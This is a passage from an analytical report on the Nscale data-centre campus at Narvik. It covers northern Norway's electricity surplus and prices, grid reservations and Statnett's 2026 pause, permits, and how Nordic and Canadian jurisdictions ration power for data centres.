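At full load, Nscale's campus would use 2.0 TWh a year, more than a fifth of the 9 TWh surplus that NVE estimates for NO4 in a year of normal weather. The 0.5 TWh it would use each quarter would add about 11 per cent to what the entire zone used in the spring of 2026.

NVE expects the surplus to halve by 2030. Nearly all of the expected decline, 4.4 TWh, comes from Melkøya, a gas-processing plant near Hammerfest that is switching to electricity from the grid. NVE expects the plant to add 3 TWh of demand between 2029 and 2030, and closing its own gas turbines will remove 1.4 TWh of generation.

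That makes it hard to tell how the forecast accounts for the Narvik campus. NVE bases its data-centre forecast on known plans and on projects with reserved grid capacity, so it has probably counted at least part of Kvandal already, and simply subtracting another 2 TWh would be wrong. But unless NVE also expects new generation or lower demand elsewhere in the north, its forecast leaves little room for a campus running at full power, which could cut the surplus by more than half.

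Much new generation is unlikely to arrive in time to help. Norway has added only about 0.6 TWh a year since 2022, and NVE thinks most of the power plants now seeking permission could open only after 2030. It expects Norway's surplus in a normal year to fall from 15 TWh to 4 TWh by 2030, while data centres increase their use from 3 TWh to 8 TWh. It warns that strong growth in data centres without matching generation would raise prices. In NO4, NVE also expects the margin for the coldest hours to fall from 1.4 GW to 0.9 GW.

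If NO4 used enough of its own electricity to keep the lines to Sweden from filling up, its price would rise towards the price in northern Sweden, which gives a rough idea of what Nscale would pay with a smaller surplus. Over the year to June 2026, Sweden's northernmost zone averaged 41 øre, 11 øre more than NO4 but still far below Germany's 107. Losing the trapped surplus would therefore not by itself make power in Narvik expensive, as long as it stays cheap in northern Sweden too.

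New lines are a bigger threat, because they could connect the whole north to more expensive regions. In the summer of 2025, power in middle Norway was almost as cheap as in the north, at 11 øre. That October, an upgraded line between Aurland and Sogndal opened, letting more electricity flow between middle and southern Norway. Middle Norway's average price rose from 14 øre in the second quarter of 2025 to 81 øre in the same quarter of 2026. NVE attributes the increase to both the new capacity and unusually low reservoirs. A developer who had picked middle Norway for its prices would still have lost most of the advantage within a year.

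The north is also getting new connections. The Aurora Line between northern Sweden and Finland opened in November 2025 and raised transmission capacity between the two countries from about 900 MW to 1,900 MW. NVE expects the line to make prices in northern Norway follow Finnish prices more closely. Finnish prices averaged 106 øre in the first quarter of 2026 and 54 øre in the second. Statnett, Norway's national grid operator, also counts the corridors between Norwegian bidding zones among its priorities. These lines benefit the country as a whole, but each one makes it easier for electricity to leave the Narvik area.

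The surplus also depends on the weather. NVE's forecasts assume a normal year. The drought of 2026 mostly spared the north, and at the end of August NO4's reservoirs were 91 per cent full, compared with 46 per cent in the southwest. In the first 35 weeks of the year, inflow to NO4's reservoirs was 1.2 TWh below average, while Middle Norway's shortfall was 7.3 TWh. A shortfall as large as Middle Norway's would use up most of NO4's current surplus, and by 2030 it would turn the expected surplus into a deficit. Stored water would soften the effect, but its owners would charge more for it.

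Price forecasts can also be wrong. An analyst at Volue Insight predicted that prices in southwestern Norway could fall by nearly 40 per cent in 2026, to around 62 øre including VAT, according to MojaNorwegia's *Will Norway Enjoy Cheaper Electricity?*. Prices actually averaged about 112 øre before VAT in the first half of the year. The forecast had not included war in the Middle East or a lack of snow. NO4 will probably stay cheaper than Germany and Britain for the rest of the decade, but the 2025 price of 10 øre is a poor guide to what Nscale will pay.

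### What a year of cheap electricity is worth

The yearly saving from cheap electricity is the site's power in megawatts, multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year and by the price difference per megawatt-hour. The half of the campus that lenders have committed to finance needs 108 MW, or 946,080 megawatt-hours a year. A price difference of $40 per megawatt-hour would save about $38 million a year.

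The actual differences with Germany and Britain are larger, but for an American company the comparison with a site at home matters more. American prices vary a lot between regions and contracts, so the table's American row uses an illustrative wholesale price of $50 per megawatt-hour. The other rows use average prices for the year to June 2026. The last column compares the saving on 108 MW with the $1.24 billion a year that Microsoft pays under its first Narvik contract.

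| Alternative site | Price difference per MWh | Yearly saving, 108 MW | Yearly saving, 230 MW | Days of Microsoft's rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, assumed $50 | $20 | $19 million | $40 million | 6 |
| Southwestern Norway | $66 | $62 million | $133 million | 18 |
| Germany | $77 | $73 million | $155 million | 21 |
| Britain | $79 | $75 million | $160 million | 22 |

These figures exclude grid fees and taxes, which differ between countries, and assume that the computers run at full load all year. They also assume that Microsoft's first five-year contract covers 108 MW, although its size is known only in chips. If the contract is for the 115 MW half of the campus instead, the savings would be about six per cent higher.

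The American row is the most sensitive to the Norwegian price. At NO4's 2025 average of $10, the difference would be $40 and the saving $38 million. In the first half of 2026, NO4 averaged $46, and a year of electricity in Narvik at that price would save less than $4 million compared with the assumed American site. Narvik's price advantage over Germany is large and fairly robust, but its advantage over a cheap part of the United States can almost disappear after one cold winter.

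Even the largest saving is small compared with the rent. Microsoft's first contract is worth about $103 million a month, and buying electricity in Narvik instead of Britain saves about three weeks' rent over a full year. Buying all the electricity for 108 MW at the British wholesale price would cost Nscale about $103 million a year, or one month's rent.

Comparing a year's saving with a month's rent exaggerates the cost of a month's delay. Nscale has to use the rent to pay for chips, buildings, staff, interest and the electricity itself, and a delay may only postpone the rent rather than cancel it.

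A fairer comparison is with the cost of the capital tied up in equipment that can't run. At the IEA's $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, a 108 MW data centre costs $4.3 billion to $5.4 billion. If capital costs ten per cent a year, each idle month costs $36 million to $45 million. The savings from choosing Narvik over Germany would then cover about two months of waiting after one year, and eight to ten months over a five-year contract. Against the assumed American site, five years of savings would cover only two or three months.

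So a developer should choose Narvik for its cheaper power if a site elsewhere would take just as long to open, but should not wait an extra year for it. If anything, this calculation overstates the case for waiting. Although it assumes that the developer has already bought all the equipment, it leaves out the customers who might go to a faster competitor and the value that chips lose as newer ones arrive.

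The discount probably matters more to Nscale than to Microsoft, which can easily do without it. Nscale's direct costs exceeded its revenue in the first half of 2026, so saving $73 million a year would help it considerably. But Nscale keeps the saving only if Microsoft's rent includes electricity. If Microsoft pays for electricity separately, Microsoft gets the saving.

Microsoft also seems to put timing before price. It gave up Nscale's site at Loughton because the electricity would arrive too late, not because of British prices, which had been high all along. It then kept its orders in Narvik, where the joint venture had already secured 230 MW of grid capacity. Across Norway, NVE expects a shortage of grid capacity to limit the growth of data centres more than the price of electricity will.

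## Getting a grid connection and permits in Norway

Nscale secured 230 MW at Narvik while the far north still had grid capacity available. A developer trying to copy the project in December 2026 would have had to wait, because Statnett, the national grid operator, had paused new reservations for data centres across Norway.

### How a project gets its megawatts

A large data centre can connect directly to Statnett's transmission grid or to the lines of a local grid company. A local connection still depends on Statnett, since the electricity has to come through its grid. At Narvik, the local company Nordkraft Industrinett runs the Skoglund substation beside the site. The company reserved capacity with Statnett and then allotted part of it to Nscale's joint venture with Aker.

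Norwegian grid companies must connect customers on objective, non-discriminatory terms, so they can't refuse a data centre because they would rather supply a smelter. But they can make a large customer wait until they can supply it safely. Statnett first checks that a project is "mature", meaning far enough along that it will probably be built. According to Statnett, it then reserves capacity at once if the existing lines have room. If an upgrade already under way will make room, it reserves capacity in the planned grid and the customer waits for the work to finish. Otherwise, the project joins the grid queue.

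To keep a reservation, the customer has to keep its project mature, which includes following its own schedule. For example, Statnett cancelled a reservation that a local grid company held for a factory belonging to Freyr, a battery company. The energy market regulator, RME, gave notice in *Varsel om vedtak i uenighetssak om markedsadgang* that it intended to find the cancellation lawful. Freyr would then lose its place in the queue, and the capacity would become available to others. Nscale also relies on a reservation in a local grid company's name.

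Statnett's 2026 revision of the maturity requirements added proof of financing and a six-year time limit. In its consultation response, the trade association Norsk Datasenterindustri (NDI, 2026) argued that a developer needs a grid reservation with a date before it can make an investment decision, so Statnett should ask for full financing only afterwards. Until then, NDI wanted Statnett to accept weaker evidence such as board resolutions, loan indications and documented equity.

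Narvik supports the association's point. The joint venture had its grid capacity by the autumn of 2025, but the banks did not agree to lend until May 2026. If Statnett had demanded full financing first, Nscale might never have got a reservation. But a board resolution is easy to pass, so requiring one does little to keep out speculative projects.

### More requests than the country's record demand

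Evertiq's *Norge stoppar ytterligare datacenter från att ansluta till elnätet* (2026) gives Statnett's national figures for data centres in November 2026. The last column compares them with Norway's record total electricity demand of about 25,000 MW.

| Status | Data centre capacity | Share of record demand |
|---|---|---|
| Connected | 800 MW | 3% |
| Reserved | 4,200 MW | 17% |
| In the queue | 9,100 MW | 36% |
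| Further enquiries | 18,000 MW | 72% |
| Total | 32,100 MW | 128% |

Norway is not expected to build everything in the grid queue. In *Datasenterindustrien om strømkøen* (Valle, 2026), Reynir Jóhannesson, the head of Norsk Datasenterindustri, points out that joining the queue is free, and he thinks much of the demand in it is not real. The same article cites a report estimating that capacity already reserved can cover most of the industry's growth.

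NVE's forecast points the same way. It expects data centres to use 5 TWh more in 2030 than in 2025. In its Narvik applications, Nscale assumes that each megawatt of capacity will use about 6.9 gigawatt-hours a year, or 79 per cent of the maximum. At that rate, 5 TWh needs only about 725 MW, less than a fifth of what Statnett has reserved. (It also means that Narvik would use about 1.6 TWh a year rather than the 2 TWh it would use at full load.)

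Statnett can't promise reserved megawatts to anyone else, even when the holder isn't using them. The consultancy THEMA (2026) found that only 15 to 36 per cent of requests to grid companies fit into the existing or planned grid. The rest have to queue with no certain connection date. NVE (2026) counted 120 data centre cases in Statnett's register, and other data centres are applying to regional grids.

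### Hemnes, Ballangsleira and Skien

Nscale's biggest Norwegian plan is a campus of up to 1 GW at Hemnes in Helgeland, southern Nordland. At 1 GW, it would have more than four times the capacity of either the Narvik campus or the 240 MW first phase of Google's data centre at Skien, in southern Norway. Its capacity would equal four per cent of Norway's record electricity demand. Viseth (2026), in *Dette burde vært sommerens store nyhet*, calculated that the campus could use 6.9 TWh a year, as much as 440,000 average Norwegian households.

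The proportional effect would be much larger in the north than nationally. Customers in NO4 used an average of about 2,100 MW in the spring of 2026, and Hemnes alone would increase that by almost half. Its 6.9 TWh would use three-quarters of the zone's present surplus and exceed the surplus that NVE expects in 2030. Building Hemnes in full would remove much of the price advantage that attracted Nscale to the region.

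Nscale had applied for 1,800 MW by June 2026, all of it in Nordland. Viseth didn't think the company would realistically get all of it. Google had applied for the second-largest amount, 1,440 MW, on top of the 126 MW it already had at Skien. If those figures are right, Google did not yet have enough grid capacity even for its first phase.

Nscale's Hemnes project was in the queue, and Valle reported that others would have to drop out before it could get its power. A 2024 list shows that Statnett had reserved 675 MW in Helgeland for projects ahead of Nscale's, including 580 MW for hydrogen and ammonia projects at Nedre Røssåga, in Hemnes municipality. Even if all the hydrogen and ammonia projects gave up their capacity, and nobody else in the queue had a better claim to it, Nscale would still be more than 400 MW short.

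The company also wants 140 MW at Ballangsleira, a second site in Narvik municipality, according to Fenstad. That request is much smaller, but the location is worse because by early May 2026 Statnett had stopped reserving capacity for large customers north of Svartisen, a glacier near the Arctic Circle. Narvik, unlike Hemnes, is north of the glacier.

Statnett (2026) blamed the northern halt partly on technology choices and delays in building a control unit for the line to Finland, and partly on the need to keep more capacity for ordinary customers using less than 5 MW. It thinks stronger lines won't be enough on their own, and that new power plants in the region are important for security of supply and for connecting more large customers. It plans to study the options.

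The reservations that Statnett has already made in the north also carry risk. Statnett (2026) warned the regulator in a letter that it might need further measures if every customer with a reservation went ahead. The system operator can forcibly disconnect customers in a shortage.

### Connecting on conditions

As in the United States, a customer can sometimes avoid the wait by accepting a conditional connection, which lets the grid company reduce or cut off the supply when the lines are under strain. The customer then has to pause its work, move it to another site or run on batteries and generators until the grid recovers.

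A data centre can save money by accepting a connection that isn't guaranteed. Microsoft's first Narvik contract brings in about $142,000 an hour, so if the site runs on 108 MW and loses 100 hours of operation a year, the lost rent comes to about $14 million. Leaving the finished equipment idle for a year while waiting for a guaranteed connection would cost $430 million to $540 million in capital.

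The bargain gets worse if the interruptions are long. A data centre can manage if it gets a few hours' notice to shed load after a line fault. But a dry, cold winter could bring weeks of restrictions, and a customer like Microsoft may not accept a contract that allows for them. Training can stop and resume from a saved copy, but a service answering users needs spare capacity elsewhere.

Politicians want to use conditional connections more. In 2026, proposals before Stortinget, the Norwegian parliament, called for the government to promote these connections and to consider a fee for unused reserved capacity. They also called for guidelines on when grid companies can run their lines with slightly smaller safety margins. MojaNorwegia's *What's Next for Electricity in Norway?* (2026) links parliament's hurry to the halt in the north.

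### The pause of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 Statnett stopped accepting new reservations for data centres until 1 August 2027 at the latest. It also stopped processing new applications for technical approval, which a data centre needs before it can connect. It did so because of both how data centres behave on the grid and how much electricity they use.

When lightning strikes a line, the voltage may dip for a fraction of a second. A data centre's backup system can react by switching the computers to batteries, so hundreds of megawatts of demand disappear at once. Power stations then produce more than customers use, which raises the grid's frequency, and other equipment may disconnect to protect itself. Statnett wants rules on when data centres may disconnect during a disturbance and how fast they may change their power use. It has to consult on them and get RME's approval.

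Nscale commented on Statnett's proposed requirements in an earlier round of this work. It supported the goal of a stable grid and accepted that such rules were needed, but worried that suppliers of backup power and control equipment wouldn't be ready in time.

Data centres with approved technical designs can still connect during the pause, and Statnett may make exceptions for smaller sites and those about to open. But only six of the 24 reservations due for connection before 1 August can proceed as normal, according to *Disse nært forestående datasentrene rammes av Statnett-frysen* (Sævold, 2026). Narvik's 230 MW reservation is therefore not enough by itself, so any hall there without an approved design would have to wait unless Statnett made an exception.

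Hemnes is worse off because Statnett also paused pending applications to connect directly to the 420-kilovolt grid, its highest voltage level, according to Enerdata's *Statnett pauses new grid capacity for data centres in Norway* (2026). A 1 GW campus would almost certainly need such a connection. Nscale had hoped to start building the first 250 MW in 2027, but it now has little chance of doing so with a secure connection.

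On the same day, the digitalisation ministry said it aimed to introduce a second restriction, a licensing scheme that would let the state favour data centres useful to society (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, *Regjeringen vil ha en kontrollert vekst av samfunnsnyttige datasentre i Norge*, 2026).

This was an abrupt change. In March, the government and Statnett told Argus that they remained committed to a "technology-neutral" connection process (*Nordic data centres to support power demand growth*, 2026). In June, the energy minister, Terje Aasland, rejected the idea that politicians should decide which industries get power first (Solberg, *Danmark vil sende datasentre bakerst i strømkøen*, 2026). On 25 August, the then digitalisation minister still opposed licensing, arguing that it would add bureaucracy and weaken investment (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Danmark, Nederland, Irland og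 Finland stiller strengere krav til datasentre enn Norge*, 2026). The government reversed that position eleven weeks later.

### Licences, registration and waste heat

Until a national scheme exists, the municipality makes the main decision about whether a data centre can be built on a site. Narvik municipality zoned Skoglund for data centres and other power-intensive industry after a long planning process. It approved the zoning plan even though the impact assessment rated the overall effect on nature as significant environmental damage.

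The developer then needs a licence from NVE for its electrical equipment. The Aker–Nscale joint venture applied on 16 October 2025 for permission to build transformers and underground cables, and NVE (2025) granted it on 8 December, 53 days later. NVE skipped external consultation because the equipment would stand on an industrial site that the municipality had already approved. The licence runs until 2075 and was based on a need for 130 MW. That is enough for only the first half of the 230 MW campus, so the second half presumably needs further approval.

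Since 1 January 2025, data centre operators have also had to register with the Norwegian Communications Authority. They must report who and where they are, what services they offer and how much power they subscribe to, and maintain adequate security, according to a ministerial letter published by Stortinget (2025). The authorities need the information partly because their own statistics are poor. NVE has found data centres registered under other industries' codes, so their electricity use can be counted under those industries.

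Waste heat caused Nscale more trouble. Anyone building a data centre of more than 2 MW has to study the costs and benefits of using its surplus heat and have NVE approve the study before construction starts. The heat could warm homes, greenhouses or fish farms, but the builder has to plan the pipes and heat exchangers early.

Nscale started building without the study. NVE raised this with the company in the summer of 2026, and on 29 September it ordered Nscale to deliver the study by 15 November or risk a coercive fine. Teknisk Ukeblad reported that NVE's director, Inga Nordberg, called the omission serious and a breach of the Energy Act. Neither NVE nor Nscale appears to have announced whether the study arrived on time or whether NVE imposed a fine.

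The order did not halt construction, so the case probably did not delay Nscale. That helps Microsoft, but it also suggests a weakness in the law, because by the deadline construction had been going on for more than a year and Nscale was studying a cooling plant that would release the heat into the fjord.

### Glomfjord: late with permits and power in hand

Nscale's smaller data centre at Glomfjord, also in Nordland, shows that a project can face long delays even after it has a site and electricity. The company planned 30 MW there, but only 6.4 MW was operating by October 2026, according to a Datacenter Dynamics investigation summarised in ServerNews' *Сдача ЦОД Nscale в норвежском Глом-фьорде отложена на полгода* (2026).

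Datacenter Dynamics' sources put the delay at about six months and blamed slow construction work, restrictions by local authorities, a transformer fire and leaks in the cooling system. When the broadcaster NRK asked, Nscale admitted to a four-month delay (Osgjerd, 2026, *Spår børskrasj for KI-sentre som bygges på gigantgjeld*).

The causes are disputed too. Bloomberg, as cited by NRK, blamed repeated leaks, technical problems and the fire. But the December 2025 fire, which destroyed electrical distribution equipment, reportedly caused no serious delay because temporary generators powered the cooling. Workers fixed the leaks within weeks. If that account is right, ordinary construction delays and the local restrictions must explain most of the lost time. Nscale had warned its customer in advance and paid no penalty. It has since brought in a 200-room floating hotel so more builders can live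 near the site.

### Who in Norway wants the data centres

The industry's main argument is that construction creates jobs. Jóhannesson told Digi.no (*Dobbel datasenterbrems vekker reaksjoner*, 2026) that companies invest billions of kroner in Norwegian data centres every month, and that most of it goes to suppliers employing builders, electricians and engineers. He warned that developers would build in other countries if the new rules made Norway less attractive. Stian Jenssen, who runs Nscale's Scandinavian business, argued similarly for Hemnes, saying that the benefits may go to Sweden if Norway doesn't use the capacity.

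Norwegian municipalities compete for data centres. A local politician in Hamar explained a vote for TikTok's data centre by saying it might otherwise go to nearby Raufoss and use just as much grid capacity there.

Permanent benefits are harder to identify. Evertiq, citing Bloomberg, mentions a Norwegian report that found that data centres create relatively few jobs once they are running and that foreign companies own about 90 per cent of the capacity. Viseth writes that Nscale's holding company is registered in the Netherlands, where holding companies can receive dividends from subsidiaries tax-free. The Norwegian operating companies are still subject to Norwegian tax, but the promised tax income is less certain because profits may end up elsewhere.

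Critics on the left want to keep the electricity for other industries. *Hvem tar kraften* (2025), from De Facto, a research centre that works for trade unions, argued that the existing way of allocating power would turn Norway's comfortable surplus into a substantial deficit, and singled out data centres and hydrogen projects. The socialist party Rødt has taken up the issue. Its member of parliament Sofie Marhaug had already asked for a list of every data centre case at Statnett, and the government replied in Stortinget's *Svar på spørsmål nr. 2086* (2025). The government's position in 2025, set out in a letter to Stortinget, was that Norwegians had to accept data centres using some of their power if they wanted to benefit from the technology.

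The digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, now says that Norway wants data centres but "can't have all types". The government's criteria for a useful data centre include digital security, emergency preparedness and access to computing power for AI. Jóhannesson doubts that politicians can draw such lines, and asks whether a chat service would count as useful. By contrast, Breivik (2026) urged the government in *Nå må vi ta grep om datasentrene* to use the pause to take control.

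Land use and reindeer herding have not been major obstacles at Narvik. The Sámi Parliament inspected the site and found no protected cultural remains, and the nearest registered reindeer pasture is on the other side of the main road. NVE concluded that the electrical installations would not affect herding. The risk to herding is greater if data centres lead Norway to build more wind farms, as many local opponents fear. Wind farms take up far more grazing land than data centres do, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the licences for two wind farms at Fosen violated the rights of Sámi herders.

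Evidence about wider public opinion is mostly indirect. Viseth thought in June that opposition was still local and that municipalities and the government were fairly welcoming. By November, Jóhannesson attributed the government's change of course to growing public pressure.

### Months lost, and to what

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Preparing the Narvik site before construction | About 24 months |
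| Electrical licence at Narvik | Under 2 months |
| Period for appeals against that licence | About 5 weeks |
| Waste-heat case at Narvik | No known delay |
| Building the first 100 MW at Narvik | About 24 months |
| Delay at Glomfjord | 4 to 6 months |
| National pause on data centres | Up to 9 months |
| Grid queue at Hemnes and Ballangsleira | No end date |

Narvik was quick partly because its substation was finished in 2024, a year before OpenAI became involved. A new applicant would also have to wait an unknown time for grid capacity, on top of everything else in the table. IT veteran Haakon Bryhni called the pause alone "an eternity in the AI industry" in *Forvirret av datasenter-frysen?* (Sævold, 2026).

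Some of the delay comes from the rule of law. An autocrat could cancel the hydrogen projects at Nedre Røssåga by decree and give their megawatts to Nscale, but Statnett has to show that a customer has failed to meet its obligations, and the customer can contest the cancellation. One company that lost its reservation has appealed RME's December 2025 decision to the energy appeals board, arguing that Statnett introduced new terms on its own and then used them to cancel. Public consultation on the technical rules also takes up part of the nine-month pause. The licence at Narvik could be appealed to the energy ministry and then to the courts.

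The longest wait is for grid capacity and has little to do with legal procedure. Statnett stopped reserving capacity in the north because it doubted that the system could supply more large customers safely, and changing the rules would not add a power station or a working control unit on the line to Finland.

Norway's courts also don't protect developers from a change of policy. Abelia, an employers' association for technology companies, complained that the November measures applied retroactively and threatened Norway's reputation as a safe place to invest. Jóhannesson thought it too early to say whether companies that hold reservations would sue. The government has proposed some protection for applicants who lose out when the authorities give other projects priority. Under a 2026 consultation paper on Regjeringen.no, these applicants could ask for a refund of their study costs and their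 contributions to new grid equipment, and grid companies would have to pay it.

Jóhannesson and Strandskog both say a licensing scheme could take years. Strandskog, who directs industrial policy at NHO, Norway's main employers' organisation, argues in *Datasenterkøen kan ryddes allerede nå* (2026) that maturity requirements and a queue fee could clear the queue within months. Jóhannesson says Poland cut its queue by 90 per cent in a few months by making applicants put down money. A fee would remove speculative projects from the Norwegian queue too, but Nscale could probably afford it and would still need a gigawatt at Hemnes.

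## Sweden, Finland, Iceland and Canada: how hosts ration low-carbon power

In late 2026 Norway was still deciding whether the state should choose between data centres. Other northern hosts have gone further. Sweden and Finland have withdrawn their tax discounts for data centres, and Iceland's state power company picks its customers. Quebec's utility wants to charge data centres double, and British Columbia has made them compete for a fixed number of megawatts. Alberta, which has gas rather than large public dams, wants developers to provide their own power stations.

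### Sweden and Finland end their tax discounts

Until July 2023, a large data centre in Sweden paid less than one öre of electricity tax per kilowatt-hour, about the same rate as a factory. Parliament then abolished the discount, and the tax rose to nearly 40 öre. By 2026 the general rate had fallen to 36 öre, with about 10 öre off in northern municipalities.

In the year to June 2026, a data centre in the far north of Sweden would have paid about 41 øre per kWh for wholesale electricity and another 26 in tax, or 67 in all (the Swedish and Norwegian currencies are worth roughly the same). In Narvik the total would be about 37, if Nscale pays the general Norwegian tax rate. Nearly two-thirds of the gap comes from tax, and the rest from cheaper wholesale electricity. For a 100 MW site running at full load, the gap is worth about $26 million a year, and Norway could remove most of it by copying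 Sweden's tax.

Developers kept announcing projects in Sweden after losing the discount. In June 2024 Microsoft announced plans to install 20,000 GPUs at its own data centres in Gävle, Sandviken and Staffanstorp. At two kilowatts per chip, the GPUs would need roughly 40 MW. In February 2026 the French AI developer Mistral announced a €1.2 billion plan for Borlänge, on a site owned by the Swedish company EcoDataCenter. That project would use about 23 MW of grid power and was due to open in 2027. Brookfield, a Canadian investment company, has announced a 750 MW campus at Strängnäs but did not name a customer at the launch.

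Finland decided in 2025 to follow Sweden and move data centres from the industrial electricity tax rate of 0.05 cents per kilowatt-hour to the general rate of 2.24 cents from July 2026. For a data centre drawing 100 MW at full load, the difference is about €19 million a year. The increase per kilowatt-hour is nearly half the Finnish wholesale price of spring 2026, but the annual sum is well under one per cent of what a 100 MW AI data centre costs to build.

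The best-known AI site in Finland is at Mäntsälä, north of Helsinki. Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam, owns the site and rents the chips to its customers. In 2024 it announced that it would triple the site's capacity to 75 MW. Microsoft is also building data centres around Helsinki, and the state-controlled Finnish energy company Fortum plans to heat homes with their waste heat.

Nscale's Finnish plan is also with Fortum, at Harjavalta in the southwest. Fortum owns hydropower and nuclear plants and can help with a supply contract, but Harjavalta, like Hemnes, is still only a site Nscale hopes to build, whereas banks have agreed to finance half of Narvik. Nscale would also have to budget for the full electricity tax at Harjavalta from the first day.

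### Iceland's state power company picks its customers

Iceland gets almost all its electricity from hydropower and geothermal plants, and no cable links its grid to another country. State-owned Landsvirkjun generates most of the power and sells it to industry through individually negotiated long-term contracts. Aluminium smelters take the largest share. A data centre can therefore get power only if Landsvirkjun or one of its smaller competitors has some left after supplying the smelters.

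Iceland may have no spare electricity in a dry year. In December 2021, when reservoirs were low, Landsvirkjun cut deliveries to some industrial customers and turned away new cryptocurrency miners. Unlike Norway, Iceland can't import electricity in such a winter.

In 2025 Nscale agreed to lease 15 MW of capacity at Verne's data centre campus near Keflavík airport in Iceland, and to install about 4,600 Blackwell chips there during 2026. The 15 MW is about a fifteenth of the power planned for Narvik. A contract can be negotiated quickly when the supplier has power to spare, but the supplier has little reason to risk a smelter's supply for a much larger new customer.

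### Quebec wants to double the price

Hydro-Québec, Quebec's government-owned utility, runs one of the largest hydropower systems in the world. Since 2023, any new customer wanting more than 5 MW has needed the provincial government's approval. The utility checks whether the grid can handle the extra load, and the government weighs the economic, social and environmental effects. The government has not set aside a fixed number of megawatts for data centres.

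Governments can choose the wrong projects when they ration power. In November 2023 Quebec granted 956 MW to eleven projects, and the largest share, about 350 MW, went to a battery factory planned by the Swedish company Northvolt. Northvolt went bankrupt in 2025. Hydro-Québec could allocate the power again, but other applicants had gone almost two years without it.

In February 2026 Hydro-Québec asked the provincial energy regulator, the Régie de l'énergie, for a separate rate to manage the expected growth of data centres (Hydro-Québec, 2026). It pointed to the special rate it had created for cryptocurrency mining, which other jurisdictions later copied. The *Texte proposé pour le nouveau tarif visant les centres de données* (2026) would apply the new rate to data centres with an authorised demand of 5 MW or more. The rate would average 13 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour, about twice what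 large customers pay now, according to Hydro-Québec. Existing data centres would get five years to adjust, while new ones would pay the full rate and still have to go through the selection process.

Thirteen Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour is about US$93 per megawatt-hour, at 1.4 Canadian dollars to the US dollar. That includes delivery, so it isn't directly comparable with Norway's wholesale prices, but it isn't low enough on its own to draw anyone to Quebec.

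Hydro-Québec's new rate probably won't keep many data centres away. If the old rate is 6.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 100 MW data centre at full load would pay an extra C$57 million a year, or about $41 million. Building the data centre costs $4 billion to $5 billion, so the increase is about one per cent of the capital cost each year. At a ten per cent cost of capital, leaving the equipment idle for a month costs about as much. La Presse Canadienne's *La hausse des tarifs d'électricité ne devrait pas dissuader les centres* (2026) also reported that the increase should not deter data centres. The new rate would raise a lot of money for Hydro-Québec, but the government would still ration power mainly through its selection process.

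Some of the smaller terms in the proposal, called Rate CD, could have more effect than the headline price. They include a charge for unused capacity and a minimum level of billed demand. A developer who reserves 200 MW and uses 50 would have to pay for the difference, whereas Norway has no such fee.

The evidence for setting the rate at exactly 13 cents is disputed. Hydro-Québec hired the consultancy Dunsky (2026) to find out whether other North American utilities have special rates for data centres and how 13 cents would compare with what data centres pay there. At an October hearing, two Dunsky consultants said they expected demand from data centres to more than double between 2024 and 2030 (Glorieux-Stryckman, 2026, *Consultants for Hydro-Québec defend proposal to double energy costs for data centres*). Growth on that scale supports some kind of control, but it doesn't show that serving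 a data centre costs twice as much as serving a smelter. Google (2026) filed expert evidence that the regulator should reject the rate and make Hydro-Québec propose one it could justify.

The government had meanwhile supported the proposed increases for data centres and cryptocurrency miners in two decrees published in early 2026, one of them *Décret 89-2026*. On 26 October Justice Élif Oral of the Quebec Superior Court struck down the decrees. According to The Canadian Press' *Hydro-Québec to boost rates for data centres despite court ruling* (2026), she held that the government may tell the regulator about its concerns but can't impose an outcome. The ruling secured developers a fair hearing but did not lower their price, because Hydro-Québec kept its request in place.

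Hydro-Québec had expected the new rate to apply in the second half of 2026. The start will almost certainly slip into 2027, because critics had yet to testify in early December (The Canadian Press, *Google, other industry actors prepare to face Hydro-Québec in data centres hearing*, 2026). Some commentary has treated the increase as settled since February. Patriquin (2026), in *Quebec shut the door on crypto*, nevertheless makes a good point about its purpose. Hydro-Québec rejected cryptocurrency mining but sees AI as a source of revenue, so doubling the price can be a way of letting data centres in.

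### British Columbia holds a competition

BC Hydro, British Columbia's public utility, used to have to serve any customer that met its conditions. In November 2025 the province passed Bill 31, which lets it treat data centres and hydrogen exporters differently. The *Industrial Electricity Allocation Framework* (2026) offers 300 MW to AI data centres and 100 MW to conventional ones over two years, and sets aside another 200 MW for hydrogen exports in a later round. Mines, forestry, factories and liquefied natural gas (LNG) plants do not have to compete for power.

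British Columbia says that AI and data centres bring limited social, economic and environmental benefits compared with electrifying its traditional industries. Adrian Dix, the energy minister at the time, defended the competition by calling an unplanned first-come, first-served system "just chaos", according to The Energy Mag's *British Columbia Opens 400MW Power Competition for AI Data Center Projects* (2026).

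Dix described 400 MW as a significant amount, about 35 per cent of the output of Site C, the province's newest large dam. That comparison understates how much of the dam's energy the data centres would use. Site C can produce 1,100 MW at its peak, but the river doesn't always run at full flow, so the dam generates only about 5.1 TWh a year. Data centres using 400 MW around the clock would need 3.5 TWh, more than two-thirds of that.

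It is also as much as the province is getting from its latest round of new power projects. The Government of British Columbia (2026) says these will supply 3,500 gigawatt-hours a year, enough for 350,000 homes, and start operating in 2032 at the earliest. A 2024 round had already secured 5,000 gigawatt-hours from ten wind and solar projects.

BC Hydro (2026) limits each project to between 10 and 145 MW. Two 145 MW projects would take 290 of the 300 MW for AI, leaving room for one 10 MW project. No single winner could build anything the size of the Narvik campus. BC Hydro can reduce the 300 MW total at any time.

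To see how the competition works, take an American-controlled developer that wants 145 MW.

It had to apply by 9 March 2026, with a letter of credit for C$25,000 per megawatt, or C$3.6 million. Joining the Norwegian queue is free. But the Canadian deposit is still less than 0.1% of the cost of a data centre worth about $6 billion or more, so it keeps out applicants with no money but hardly tests whether a well-funded developer is serious.

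BC Hydro then checked three minimum requirements. The developer had to show that it could finance the project, offer at least ten per cent more than the normal electricity rate, and agree to cut its demand by at least a tenth for at least 144 hours a year, on 24 hours' notice and without compensation. Ten per cent of 145 MW for 144 hours is about 2,100 megawatt-hours, or 0.16 per cent of what the site could use in a year. At the rent per megawatt in Microsoft's first contract at Narvik, the lost rent would be about $2.7 million a year, which almost any AI company would accept for an earlier connection.

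A developer that passed had until 4 May to request a study of its connection and pay a fee of up to C$75,000. BC Hydro promised the results by 11 August. It studied each project as if the others didn't exist, and warned that its cost estimates could rise. The developer then had two weeks to revise its price and its offer to cut demand. It could withdraw without losing its deposit until 1 September, but had to decide before it knew the final cost of its connection.

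The scoring came next.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Cost and benefit to BC Hydro, including revenue and flexible demand | 30% |
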